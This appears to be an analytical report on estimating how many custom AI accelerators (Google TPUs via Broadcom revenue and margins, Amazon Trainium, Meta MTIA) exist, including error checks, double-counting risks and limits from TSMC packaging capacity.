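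Broadcom does not publish its margin on XPUs. Epoch AI uses a range of 50–65%, with a central value of 60%, based on conflicting evidence. In early 2024 chief executive Hock Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%. During 2025 executives repeatedly said XPU margins were lower than the company's, and hinted that they were also lower than the semiconductor division's, which were in the mid to high 60s. UBS estimated 55%. On the call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said AI margins would be fairly consistent with those of Broadcom's other semiconductors. The semiconductor division's margin was 68% that quarter.

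Broadcom's results for two later quarters offer a rough check. AllMind AI's transcript *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* gives semiconductor revenue of $15.0 billion and a gross margin of about 70% for the quarter to early May 2026. Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* gives $20.8 billion and about 67% for the quarter to early August. Gross profit therefore rose by about $3.5 billion. XPU revenue rose by about $5.7 billion, which was nearly all of the division's growth. If about $0.1 billion of the added profit came from growth in other products, the margin on the extra XPU revenue was about 59%. Because the published margins are rounded, it could be anywhere from 56% to 62%. The result supports Epoch AI's central value if margins on Broadcom's other chips held steady between the two quarters.

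This kind of evidence is fragile. On the September call, which covered the August quarter, chief financial officer Amie Thuener gave the division's margin as 76% in her prepared remarks, then corrected it to 67% when answering a question. With the uncorrected figure, the same calculation gives an XPU margin above 90%.

Broadcom probably buys the memory for its XPUs and includes it in the price. Thuener attributed Broadcom's falling gross margin to the growing share of XPUs and "their increasing memory content", and Tan listed HBM among the supplies behind his forecast. However, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), a trade magazine's account of the August-quarter call, reports that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. If that were true of XPUs, Epoch AI's bill of materials would be too high. It is also unclear how much profit Broadcom makes on the memory. An extra $1,000 of memory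 raises the price by $2,500 if Broadcom earns its usual 60% margin on it, but by only $1,000 if Broadcom passes it on at cost.

Other estimates mostly support the prices in the table. One semiconductor research firm puts the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, but the v7 at only $8,000. Another analyst estimates $13,000 for the v7, and The Information reported $12,000. If Epoch AI's production cost is right, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31–43%, below the range that Tan rejected. The higher prices are therefore more plausible, although they rest on few sources.

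### What $12 billion buys

The number of chips Google bought in 2025 depends on which models it chose. The table shows the result if Google had spent the whole $12 billion on a single model at the median price. According to Google's published specifications, the v6e performs 1,836 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the v5p 918 trillion (twice its 16-bit rate) and the v7 4,614 trillion. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion.

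| Model | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v6e | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million | $4,400 |
| v5p | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million | $13,000 |
| v7 | 1.0 million | 2.3 | 2.3 million | $5,200 |

Confusing the v6e with the v7 would make an estimate wrong by a factor of 2.9 in chips but only about 1.2 in H100e, because the v7 costs about three times as much and is about two and a half times as fast. The v5p, however, costs more than the v6e and is half as fast, so totals in H100e still differ by a factor of three between the extreme cases.

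Google bought a mix of TPU versions, which Epoch AI estimates from product announcements, trade reporting and conversations with TPU experts. According to this evidence, Broadcom switches TPU production quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. The v6e replaced the v5e in late 2024. Epoch AI assumes that v5p production continued alongside the v6e at a fairly constant rate through fiscal 2025, and that the v7 entered production in the second half of that year.

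If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on the v6e, moving 20% of it ($2.4 billion) to the v7 would reduce the number of chips by 13% and the computing power by 3%. Moving the $2.4 billion to the v5p instead would reduce the number of chips by 6% and the computing power by 13%. The estimate of computing power in 2025 is therefore most sensitive to the share of the v5p, an older chip whose production level Epoch AI had to assume.

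The mix of TPU models mattered less in 2024. A v5e performs about a fifth as many operations as an H100, so it cost about $13,500 per H100e, close to the figure for the v5p. Until the v6e arrived, $7–7.5 billion a year bought about 0.55 million H100e, however Google divided the money between the v5e and v5p.

Converting to H100e also works better for some TPUs than others. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where computing speed is usually the bottleneck. It classes the v7 as a training-focused chip, but Tan describes it as optimised for inference (running finished models), where memory often matters more. If Google bought the v7 partly in place of the v6e, Epoch AI would also need to revise its assumption that training and inference chips come from separate production lines.

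### Which step matters most

The steps in the calculation vary in how strong their evidence is and how much uncertainty they add to the result. The last column shows the highest plausible result divided by the lowest when only that step varies.

| Step | Value | Evidence | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI revenue | $12.2 billion (2024), about $20 billion (2025) | Disclosed by Broadcom | 1.0 |
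| XPU share | 65–70% | Said on earnings calls | 1.1 |
| Google's spending, 2024 | $7–7.5 billion | Calculated, using Meta's disclosure | 1.1 |
| Google's spending, 2025 | $11–13 billion | Estimated by third parties | 1.2 |
| Cost to make a v7 | $4,600–5,500 | Estimated by third parties | 1.2 |
| Broadcom's margin | 50–65% | Hinted on earnings calls, estimated by third parties | 1.4 |
| Product mix | Varies by quarter | Estimated by third parties | Depends on the models |
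| Speed of each chip | 2.3 H100e for a v7 | Disclosed by Google | 1.0 |

Uncertainty about Broadcom's margin contributes most to the width of the interval for a given model. If the errors in 2025 spending, production cost and margin are independent, they combine to a ratio of about 1.5 for the v7, and the margin contributes about two-thirds of the variance. Epoch AI's interval for the whole TPU stock at the end of 2025 has a similar ratio, but the comparison is loose because not all the ranges in the table are meant to cover 90% of the possibilities.

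More data also won't average out an error in the assumed margin. If Broadcom earned 50% instead of 60%, the estimated prices would be 25% too high and the counts 20% too low in every quarter and for every model. Errors in the product mix, however, can cancel out over time, since an estimator may assign the v7 too large a share in one quarter and too small a share in the next.

### Broadcom's 2026 quarters

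Broadcom's revenue has grown much faster than Google's 2025 spending would suggest. Its AI revenue in the quarter to 2 August 2026 was 54% higher than in the previous quarter (Broadcom, 2026). That figure comes from a quotation from Tan in the press release, where the financial tables divide revenue only into semiconductors and software. Broadcom gave the XPU share on the earnings call.

| Quarter to | AI revenue | XPU share | XPU revenue |
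|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2026 | $10.8 billion | Just over 60% | About $6.5 billion |
| 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion | 73% | $12.2 billion |
| 1 November 2026 | $21.7 billion (forecast) | Not yet published | – |

The old range of 65–70% would have made estimates of XPU revenue 8–16% too high in the May quarter and 4–11% too low in the August quarter. Most of that error cancels over the two quarters, but the estimates would have understated how sharply deliveries accelerated, since XPU revenue nearly doubled in three months. According to MarketBeat, an investment news site, Tan said that networking's share of almost 40% in the May quarter was probably a high point, and that about 30% was more typical.

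On the September call, Tan said that XPU "shipments" were up more than 3.5 times in a year, a remark Constellation Research also quotes. He was probably referring to the value of shipments rather than the number of chips, because XPU revenue rose by a factor of about 3.6 over the same period, from 65% of $5.2 billion to 73% of $16.7 billion. Prices per chip have risen with each new generation, so the number of chips must have grown more slowly than revenue.

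If TPUs brought in 78% of the $12.2 billion in revenue, as in HSBC's forecast for 2026, Epoch AI's third-quarter estimate of about 800,000 TPUs implies an average price of about $11,900. At 90%, the average would be about $13,700. Both prices are within Epoch AI's range for the v7. The TPU share was probably nearer 90%, because OpenAI's chip had only begun to ship and Meta's newest was not due to enter production until the following quarter. An average above $12,000 would also make sense if Broadcom was charging more for memory, or if the newer v8i, which it began shipping to Google that quarter, costs more than the v7. Epoch AI's published prices stop at the v7, so there is little outside evidence for the v8i's price.

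Broadcom's next results are due on 9 December 2026, according to *Broadcom Aktie* (2026), a German investor page. If XPUs make up 70–73% of the forecast $21.7 billion, they will have brought in $15–16 billion.

### Six customers

Broadcom now has six XPU customers. Google and Anthropic buy TPUs, OpenAI has a chip called Jalapeño, and Meta has a series called MTIA. Broadcom hasn't named the other two, but it said on its June call that they had placed orders worth $6 billion, with deliveries due to begin in late 2026.

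To estimate the total number of TPUs from Broadcom's XPU revenue, an analyst must now subtract revenue from OpenAI, Meta and the two unnamed customers, but not from Anthropic, which buys TPUs. To estimate only the chips that Google itself buys, the analyst must subtract Anthropic's purchases too. This distinction matters more as sales to outside buyers grow, but analysts don't always make clear which number they mean. HSBC's 78% for "Google", for example, could include or exclude TPUs that Broadcom delivers to Anthropic.

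Broadcom does not publish revenue by customer, but Tan has described customers' plans in gigawatts, the electrical power the equipment will need. Anthropic is to add 1 gigawatt of TPU v7 in 2026 and 5 gigawatts of TPU v8i in 2027. OpenAI is to add 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027. On the June call, Tan put planned shipments for 2027 at about 10 gigawatts, which leaves about 3.7 gigawatts for Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers. TPUs would make up 87% of Broadcom's XPU capacity that year if Google took all of the remainder, and 69% if it took half.

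The difference between those two cases is larger than the uncertainty about Google's spending in 2025. It would also matter more in dollar terms, since Broadcom expects its AI revenue to reach about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. If XPUs bring in 70% of the 2027 total and each gigawatt costs about the same for every customer, the 18-point difference would be about $14 billion, more than Google's estimated TPU spending in 2025.

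Gigawatts are also a poor guide to when Broadcom books revenue. Tan said that the company can ship more chips than its forecast assumes, but customers may not have data centres ready for them. He also said that the roughly 30 gigawatts planned for fiscal 2027 and 2028 need not all be running by the end of fiscal 2028. Sources also differ on the forecast itself. CRN quotes Tan as saying that Broadcom "will ship" $350 billion of AI semiconductors in those two years, while Statementdog's transcript has "won't ship". CRN's version must be right, since the forecasts of $115 billion and $230 billion for the two years add up to $345 billion.

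Some customers' financial disclosures will help. Anthropic's IPO prospectus discloses five-year equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. Like Meta's $987 million, this figure comes from the buyer and doesn't rely on Broadcom's hints. But it is much harder to convert into a number of chips, because it is a sum of lease payments over several years. *Broadcom Aktie* describes the leased equipment as complete TPU computing systems, with deliveries starting in 2027.

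### MediaTek's part of the work

MediaTek supplies the v8t, the training version of the eighth TPU generation, and Broadcom supplies the v8i. (Counterpoint's January forecast had the suppliers reversed.) Because Google will pay MediaTek for the v8t, a count based only on Broadcom's revenue will be a minimum for Google's TPUs. If MediaTek supplied a fifth of Google's chips, the true number would be 25% higher than the Broadcom count.

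The size of MediaTek's share is uncertain. Tan said on the August-quarter call that the v8i was shipping ahead of the v8t, even though work on the v8t had started earlier. He has an interest in presenting a rival as slow, and his remark doesn't indicate how many v8t chips Google has ordered. Broadcom accepts that it will lose some of the work. Tan told analysts in June that he expected "some diversity of sources" for Google, though Google had committed to spend a very large sum with Broadcom under a long-term agreement. By September he described the agreement as worth "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year.

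An estimator could add MediaTek's revenue to Broadcom's, but would first have to find out how much of MediaTek's revenue came from TPUs. The estimator would also need a new price per chip, because Broadcom's margin may not apply to a competitor. If Google bought the memory or the wafers itself and paid MediaTek only for design and related services, MediaTek's revenue per chip would be much lower, and dividing its revenue by a Broadcom-style price would greatly undercount the chips. According to Epoch AI, Marvell and Alchip already earn much less from their work on Amazon's chips than Broadcom does from TPUs.

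### Networking and racks

The XPU share is the only public figure that separates chips from networking in Broadcom's AI revenue. Networking revenue is no substitute for it, because Broadcom also sells switches to companies that don't use its XPUs, including for GPU clusters. Broadcom expects networking to grow as fast as XPUs over the next few years, but the two quarters in the table show how much the split can vary in the short term. If Broadcom stopped announcing the share, an estimator would have to assume a range such as 60–73%, which would add about as much uncertainty as the production cost of a v7 does now.

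Sales of complete racks could also distort the estimate, because a rack contains switches, cables, power equipment and other parts as well as XPUs. If Broadcom sold whole racks and counted the proceeds as XPU revenue, the XPU share would rise without any increase in chips. For example, if a fifth of XPU revenue paid for the other parts, dividing all of it by a chip price would give a count 25% too high. If Broadcom reported the racks separately, the XPU share would fall, and an estimator who didn't notice the change would miss the chips in those racks.

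Broadcom's statements about racks are hard to reconcile. On its earnings call for the third quarter of fiscal 2025, it said that its fourth customer had ordered more than $10 billion of "AI racks" based on its XPUs. Asked in June 2026 about sales of racks and chips, Tan said "No racks" and added that Broadcom only did chips. Then in October 2026 the company filed a notice about a guarantee covering leases of custom AI racks. Equibles, a site that summarises company filings, puts Broadcom's maximum liability under the guarantee at about $43 billion.

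One way to reconcile them is that Broadcom sells chips to a financing vehicle, which pays other companies to build the racks and then leases them to the AI developer. Broadcom has set up such a platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to supply computing capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first stage raised $35 billion for 1 gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity. On the August-quarter call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated from Tan's forecasts that Broadcom would earn only about $11–12 billion per gigawatt. The $35 billion may cover much more than racks, but the gap between the two figures is consistent with Broadcom selling chips and networking while others supply the rest.

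The leases could also affect when chips are counted. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $161 billion comes to about $32 billion a year for five years, but the equipment is installed near the start. If Broadcom owned the racks and recorded the rent as it came in, its revenue would lag well behind deliveries. If it sells the chips to a financing vehicle, it can record the sale on delivery, and the usual method still works. Thuener's description of the platform, in which outside investors finance the assets, suggests a sale of this kind. The accounting for the new leases will matter for estimates of TPUs in 2027, when Anthropic is on track to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest XPU customer.

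## Chips that companies build for themselves, and what changes when they sell them

Outsiders can use Broadcom's revenue to estimate TPU production, but they have no comparable figure for Amazon's Trainium. Amazon owns Annapurna Labs, which designs the chip, and pays its outside design partners comparatively little, so no supplier's revenue comes close to the full value of the chips Amazon receives.

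### What self-supply leaves in the accounts

Nvidia records the price of each GPU it sells as revenue, but when Amazon has TSMC make a Trainium for Amazon's own data centres, no company records the sale of an accelerator. TSMC and the memory makers record revenue for manufacturing and parts, but combine it with revenue from everything else they sell. Amazon treats the chip as equipment, so it counts the cost as capital spending, which then reduces its profit a little each year as the chip ages.

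Outsiders can't tell from Amazon's total capital spending whether it bought one million Trainium2 chips or two million. Amazon (2026) reported purchases of property and equipment of $131.8 billion for 2025, as a single line in its cash-flow statement. A large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, and the total also covers robots and satellites. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. At that price, an extra million chips would add $4 billion, or 3%, to the 2025 total.

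Capital spending is better evidence for Microsoft and Meta, which buy most of their accelerators from Nvidia. From capital spending alone, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 11%. It adopted shares of 21% and 13%, based mainly on analysts' estimates. The same check is of little use for Google, which spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and probably several times that on the data centres around them. It will also become less useful for Microsoft and Meta as they install more of their own chips.

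Rental income is also hard to convert into a number of chips. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents Trainium to customers and also uses it to run services such as Bedrock, which gives customers access to many companies' AI models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that a chip in the cloud works for five or six years, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Revenue in any quarter therefore depends on all the chips installed over several years, how heavily they are used, and the rent for each generation. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which include this income along with income from ordinary computing, storage and rented Nvidia GPUs.

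### The Trainium2 test

Amazon's Trainium2, launched in late 2024, provides the clearest test so far of an outside estimate of custom chip numbers. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them. On 5 February, Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". The estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI's largest known error for Nvidia, on the Blackwell generation, was about 15%.

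The 1.1 million chips that didn't exist would have provided about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The error hardly affects the global total, but it matters much more for comparing Amazon with Google or estimating how much computing power Anthropic can use.

The January estimate relied on evidence from Project Rainier, the data centres that Amazon built to supply Anthropic. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate how many chips were running at two campuses, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Mississippi. It then had to judge what share of all Trainium2 chips those campuses held. In February, after Amazon's announcement, it published a version of the model with these inputs:

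| Input, end of 2025 | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1,000,000 |
| Trainium2 in Mississippi | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | none given | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | none given | 60–90% |
| Result: all Trainium2 | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

Taking the middle of each share, the calculation is

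(714,000 + 320,000) ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.8 million,

which is close to the 1.9 million from the full simulation. The two shares produce most of the spread. With both at the top of their ranges, the result is 1.35 million, just below Amazon's figure. With both at the bottom it is 2.5 million, the same as the January estimate. The model can therefore produce either number without any change to the count of chips at the campuses.

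There was little evidence for the shares. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before most of Rainier existed, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year, so Rainier could hold at most about 85% of Anthropic's chips. SemiAnalysis also said that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more capacity than Amazon itself. Amazon said that Trainium2 revenue grew 150% from one quarter to the next as Rainier came online, which also suggested that Rainier made up most of the fleet. Neither source gave a figure for Anthropic's share, and Epoch AI calls its 60–90% range a "rough guess".

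The January estimate assumed too many Trainium2 chips outside Rainier. If Rainier's campuses held 1.03 million, the estimate implied almost 1.5 million elsewhere, while Amazon's total implies fewer than 0.4 million. Rainier therefore held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips by Amazon's figure, compared with 41% by the January estimate.

The count at the campuses may also have been too high. Amazon's February announcement put Project Rainier at "500,000+" chips, and the company had confirmed nearly 500,000 at New Carlisle by October 2025. If New Carlisle held exactly 500,000 at the end of the year, the two campuses held 820,000, and the middle shares would give a total of 1.4 million. But Amazon had planned to reach 1 million by then, so "500,000+" could be an outdated milestone.

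Epoch AI's delivery schedule gives another reason to doubt the campus count. It divides Amazon's 1.4 million chips into roughly 300,000 delivered in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second. That makes 750,000 by mid-2025, about the same as its estimate for the campuses at that date. Both can be right only if Amazon had sent every Trainium2 to the two campuses and none to Bedrock or to Anthropic's earlier clusters. Either deliveries ran ahead of this schedule or the campuses filled more slowly than the satellite data suggested.

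Even with a lower campus count, the January estimate doesn't fit Amazon's total. With 820,000 chips at the campuses, that total leaves only 580,000 elsewhere, about two-fifths of what the estimate required. A later article, iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*, relays Bloomberg's reporting that Anthropic worked with Amazon in 2025 to get more than a million Trainium chips running. If most of those were Trainium2, Anthropic had at least 70% of the total.

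The February model's interval includes 1.4 million, but that is weak evidence that the method works, because Epoch AI knew Amazon's figure when it published the model. The January estimate is a better test because Epoch AI made it without knowing that figure.

### What "landed" leaves open

Amazon's figure is a minimum, since Jassy said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI reasons that Amazon would have said so if it had 1.5 million chips. "Landed" could mean delivered to Amazon or running in a data centre. "Fully subscribed" suggests the chips are running, since customers can't use chips that haven't been installed. Amazon gave no date for the count, but it probably describes 5 February rather than 31 December, because the statement appeared outside the section on quarterly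 results.

On Epoch AI's delivery schedule, Amazon received about 25,000 Trainium2 chips a week in the second half of 2025. If "landed" means delivered by 5 February and deliveries continued at that rate, Amazon had about 1.3 million chips at the end of December. If it means running on 5 February, and a chip takes a quarter to go from delivery to operation, Amazon had received about 1.6 million by the end of December. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way. The figure of 2.5 million was far too high under either reading.

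A much earlier forecast came closer. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, based on how TSMC was allocating its packaging capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated that Trainium2 production in 2025 was about four times as high as in 2024, which would put 2024 at about 275,000 and the two-year total at about 1.4 million. This is probably a little closer than the method would usually get, because Morgan Stanley made its forecast before most of the chips existed, and production should be somewhat ahead of deliveries while packaged chips are built into servers. But an estimate based on packaging capacity covers every Trainium2, wherever Amazon installs it, so it avoids the guess about other sites that made the January estimate inaccurate.

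No company statement establishes how many of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips Amazon has. A chart by SemiAnalysis implies that Amazon received about 200,000 in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds that year, which would leave about 1 million excluding Trainium2. Epoch AI considers the difference unimportant because the older chips are only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. They would make up about 4% of Amazon's custom computing power using the low estimate and 18% using the high one.

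### What companies say about their own chips

Amazon's total for Trainium2 is unusually precise. Meta has said only that it has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000. It also doesn't separate MTIA generations, so nobody can convert the count into H100e. Meta's chips pass through Broadcom, and Meta has at least disclosed its spending with that company. Microsoft has said almost nothing about how many Maia accelerators it has installed.

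Amazon hasn't done the same for Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. In February 2026 it said that customers would probably commit to nearly all the supply by mid-year, but it didn't say how large the supply was. Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast had included 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025. Epoch AI judged that evidence too old and left Trainium3 out of its February model, so the model may underestimate Amazon's total.

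Amazon has spoken more often about the chip business's annual revenue run rate, which is the latest period's revenue scaled up to a full year:

| Results for | Run rate | What Amazon included |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over $25 billion | "Chips business" |

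Graviton is a general-purpose processor, and Nitro is a family of chips that handle networking, storage and security inside AWS servers. Neither is an AI accelerator. Growth of 100% a year would lift a $10 billion run rate to about $12 billion in one quarter, so a good deal of the jump to $20 billion came from adding Nitro, unless growth was far faster. Amazon's first-quarter release lists the three product lines, but its release for the following quarter, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, doesn't list them when it describes the $25 billion.

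Jassy has also estimated that the business would bring in about $50 billion a year if Amazon sold its chips, including those AWS uses itself, instead of renting them out (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). This is more than the $20 billion run rate because a sale brings in the whole price at once, while rent arrives over years and the fleet was still growing quickly.

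The $50 billion gives a rough ceiling on Trainium volumes. SemiAnalysis estimates the price of a Trainium3 at $20,000–25,000, according to iDNES.cz, compared with $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200. These prices probably include a share of the server and its networking, since $53,000 is more than the price per GPU of a whole GB200 rack. If all $50 billion came from Trainium3 at $20,000–25,000 each, it would correspond to 2.0–2.5 million chips a year. The true number must be lower because the $50 billion includes an amount for Graviton and Nitro that Amazon hasn't disclosed.

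In October 2026 Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That is about 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, repeated the figure in December, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. Neither split it between Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs.

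Amazon plans to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years, which allows a guess at the split. If that means 1 million a year, about 1.25 million of the chips installed each year would be Amazon's own. If the 2 million are dies rather than packages, Amazon's own chips would rise to 1.75 million. Both results would be lower if Amazon were also installing GPUs it had already ordered. The calculation also compares a rate from late 2026 with purchases that run to 2028. DIGITIMES's forecast of 2.55 million Amazon chips in 2027 is higher than either result, and higher than the rate at which Amazon was installing accelerators of every make. Amazon could still reach 2.55 million. StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July call with a summary, reports that AWS expects to have twice as much power capacity at the end of 2027 as in 2025.

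Customers' commitments are larger but even harder to convert into compute. MarketBeat puts revenue commitments for Trainium at over $225 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but that money covers electricity, buildings and service as well as chips, over an unspecified number of years. In its release for the same quarter, Amazon said that OpenAI had committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of current and future generations. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that by October, Amazon's combined figure for Trainium and Graviton commitments had grown more than twentyfold in a year, a rate that can't be applied to either chip alone.

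### TPUs with outside owners

A custom chip is easy to attribute as long as its designer keeps it. Epoch AI's rule of crediting every TPU to Google becomes inaccurate once outsiders own some of them. Outsiders can now get access to TPUs in several ways, and each leaves different records.

| How the buyer gets TPUs | Sales of the chip | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rents from Google's cloud | Broadcom to Google | Google | Anthropic |
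| Anthropic leases systems financed by outside investors | Probably Broadcom to a financing vehicle | The vehicle or its investors | Anthropic |
| A company buys from Google | Broadcom to Google, then Google to the buyer | The buyer | The buyer or its customers |

A chip is recorded as sold twice only if Google resells it. Suppose Google buys 100,000 TPU v7 chips from Broadcom at $12,000 each and sells them to Meta for $20,000 each. Broadcom reports $1.2 billion in revenue and Google reports $2 billion. An estimator who divides each company's revenue by its price per chip and adds the results will count 200,000 chips instead of 100,000. To avoid this, the estimator should count each chip once, at the first sale, and use Google's revenue only to move chips from Google's total to Meta's.

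That rule requires separate figures for the TPUs that Google sells and those it rents out, since both could appear in its cloud revenue. Capital spending should help a little in separating them. The cost of a TPU that Google keeps belongs in Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment, which exceeded $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to D'Innocenzio. A company normally records goods that it intends to resell as inventory. As Google sells more TPUs, its capital spending will therefore understate its purchases from Broadcom, and an estimator who scales TPU purchases with that spending, as Epoch AI did in one of its estimates for 2025, will get too low a number.

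Leases create a different risk of double counting. A TPU in a system that Anthropic leases could appear in Broadcom's revenue, in the financing vehicle's accounts and in Anthropic's $161 billion of lease commitments. An estimator is unlikely to add these by accident because they are different kinds of sums. An estimator is more likely to combine a list of owners with a list of users, which would count a TPU that Anthropic rents from Google in both companies' totals.

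Crediting a chip to the wrong owner doesn't change the world total, but it can change a company's share considerably. Anthropic was due to add 1 gigawatt of TPU v7 in 2026. If Broadcom's revenue is $11–12 billion per gigawatt, with about 70% of it from chips priced at $12,000 each, that is roughly 670,000 TPUs, or 1.5 million H100e. If Anthropic or its financiers own these chips but an estimator assigns them to Google, the estimate of Google's total would be too high by almost a third of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025. The $11–12 billion comes from forecasts for later years, so the calculation only indicates the scale.

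iDNES.cz reports that Anthropic is building a team to develop its own chips. If the team succeeds, Anthropic could be using rented Trainium chips, rented and leased TPUs, and chips of its own design, and only the last group would be easy to attribute to it.

### Whether selling will force more disclosure

Amazon intends to sell Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. According to StatementDog, it was still evaluating the idea in July 2026. By the October call Jassy had a target date, but Amazon has published no prices or way to order, according to Infobae. Amazon wants to begin with complete systems that customers can connect in their own data centres, and it expects TSMC's limited capacity to be one of the main obstacles.

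Once Amazon starts selling Trainium, outsiders will have revenue that they can, in principle, divide by a price to estimate how many chips it sold. Press reports and analysts' estimates of what buyers paid should follow, as they did for the H100. For now, the only price evidence is a handful of estimates by SemiAnalysis, which show that dividing by the wrong figure could cause a large error. If Amazon sells systems at $20,000–25,000 per chip and an estimator divides by a bare-chip cost, such as the $4,000 for Trainium2, the estimated chip count will be five or six times too high.

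Accounting rules don't require Amazon to publish unit numbers, and they may not require it to publish Trainium revenue either. Nvidia has to disclose customers that reach 10% of its revenue. Amazon's net sales were $716.9 billion in 2025, so a buyer would have to spend more than $70 billion a year with Amazon to reach that threshold. At $25,000 per chip, that would buy nearly 3 million Trainiums. US rules also generally require a company to report an operating segment separately once it reaches 10% of revenue. Jassy's $50 billion, which includes the chips AWS uses itself, is 7% of 2025 sales. According to Infobae, that figure could double by the end of 2027, which might take it past 10%. Even then, Amazon could run the chip business as part of AWS and report the two together.

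Amazon will also sell only some of its chips. Jassy told analysts that TSMC allocates a limited number to each customer every year, so Amazon has to choose between selling a chip and putting it in its own cloud. A sale brings in revenue as soon as the chip leaves inventory, while a chip in the cloud earns more over its life. Infobae reports that Amazon will probably review the balance every year. An estimator who learned that Amazon had sold 200,000 chips would still not know whether it had kept 500,000 or 2 million.

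A shift from renting chips out to selling them could also look like growth in the number of chips. Suppose Amazon could sell a chip for $25,000 or rent it out for a total of $50,000 over five years. Selling 100,000 chips would add $2.5 billion to one quarter's revenue, while renting them out would add $250 million a quarter. Selling those chips instead of renting them out would therefore raise that quarter's chip revenue by $2.25 billion, with no more chips in the world. The run rates that Amazon has published so far would become harder to interpret, because they don't separate sales from rentals.

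Investors are the most likely source of pressure for more detail. Nvidia's executives comment on the product mix every quarter because accelerators are most of what the company sells, and analysts can't forecast its revenue without knowing the mix. Amazon's executives also have to cover shopping, advertising and the rest of AWS on their earnings calls, which leaves less time for chips. Amazon gave its Trainium2 total when the number was impressive and every chip had a customer, but it doesn't have to publish a disappointing one.

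Buyers may disclose more about chip sales than sellers do. Meta disclosed its $987 million of spending with Broadcom, and Anthropic disclosed its lease commitments. A company that buys Trainium systems may likewise have to explain the purchase to its investors. Such disclosures will probably also be in dollars, and they will appear only when the purchase is large for the buyer.

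## Counting from packaging, memory and wafers

Amazon's accounts don't show how many Trainium chips it receives, but nearly all of them go through the same TSMC packaging process as Nvidia's GPUs. The number of wafers TSMC can package in a year therefore limits how many leading accelerators the world can make, whoever designs them. Morgan Stanley's forecast for Trainium2, one of the better outside estimates of a custom chip, was based on this kind of evidence.

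### What every leading accelerator needs

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC sets an accelerator's logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. TSMC does this work on 300 mm wafers, so analysts state packaging capacity in wafers per month. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its dataset of chip components.

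Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market by value in 2025, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than the four combined. Packaging and memory therefore set much tighter limits on estimates of accelerator output than logic wafers do. A limit based on logic wafers would be about ten times actual output, which makes it nearly useless as a check.

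TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity either. Epoch AI starts from industry analysts' figures of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes steady growth in between. The midpoints give an average of about 53,750 a month, or 645,000 for 2025, with a range of 600,000 to 690,000 from the low and high figures.

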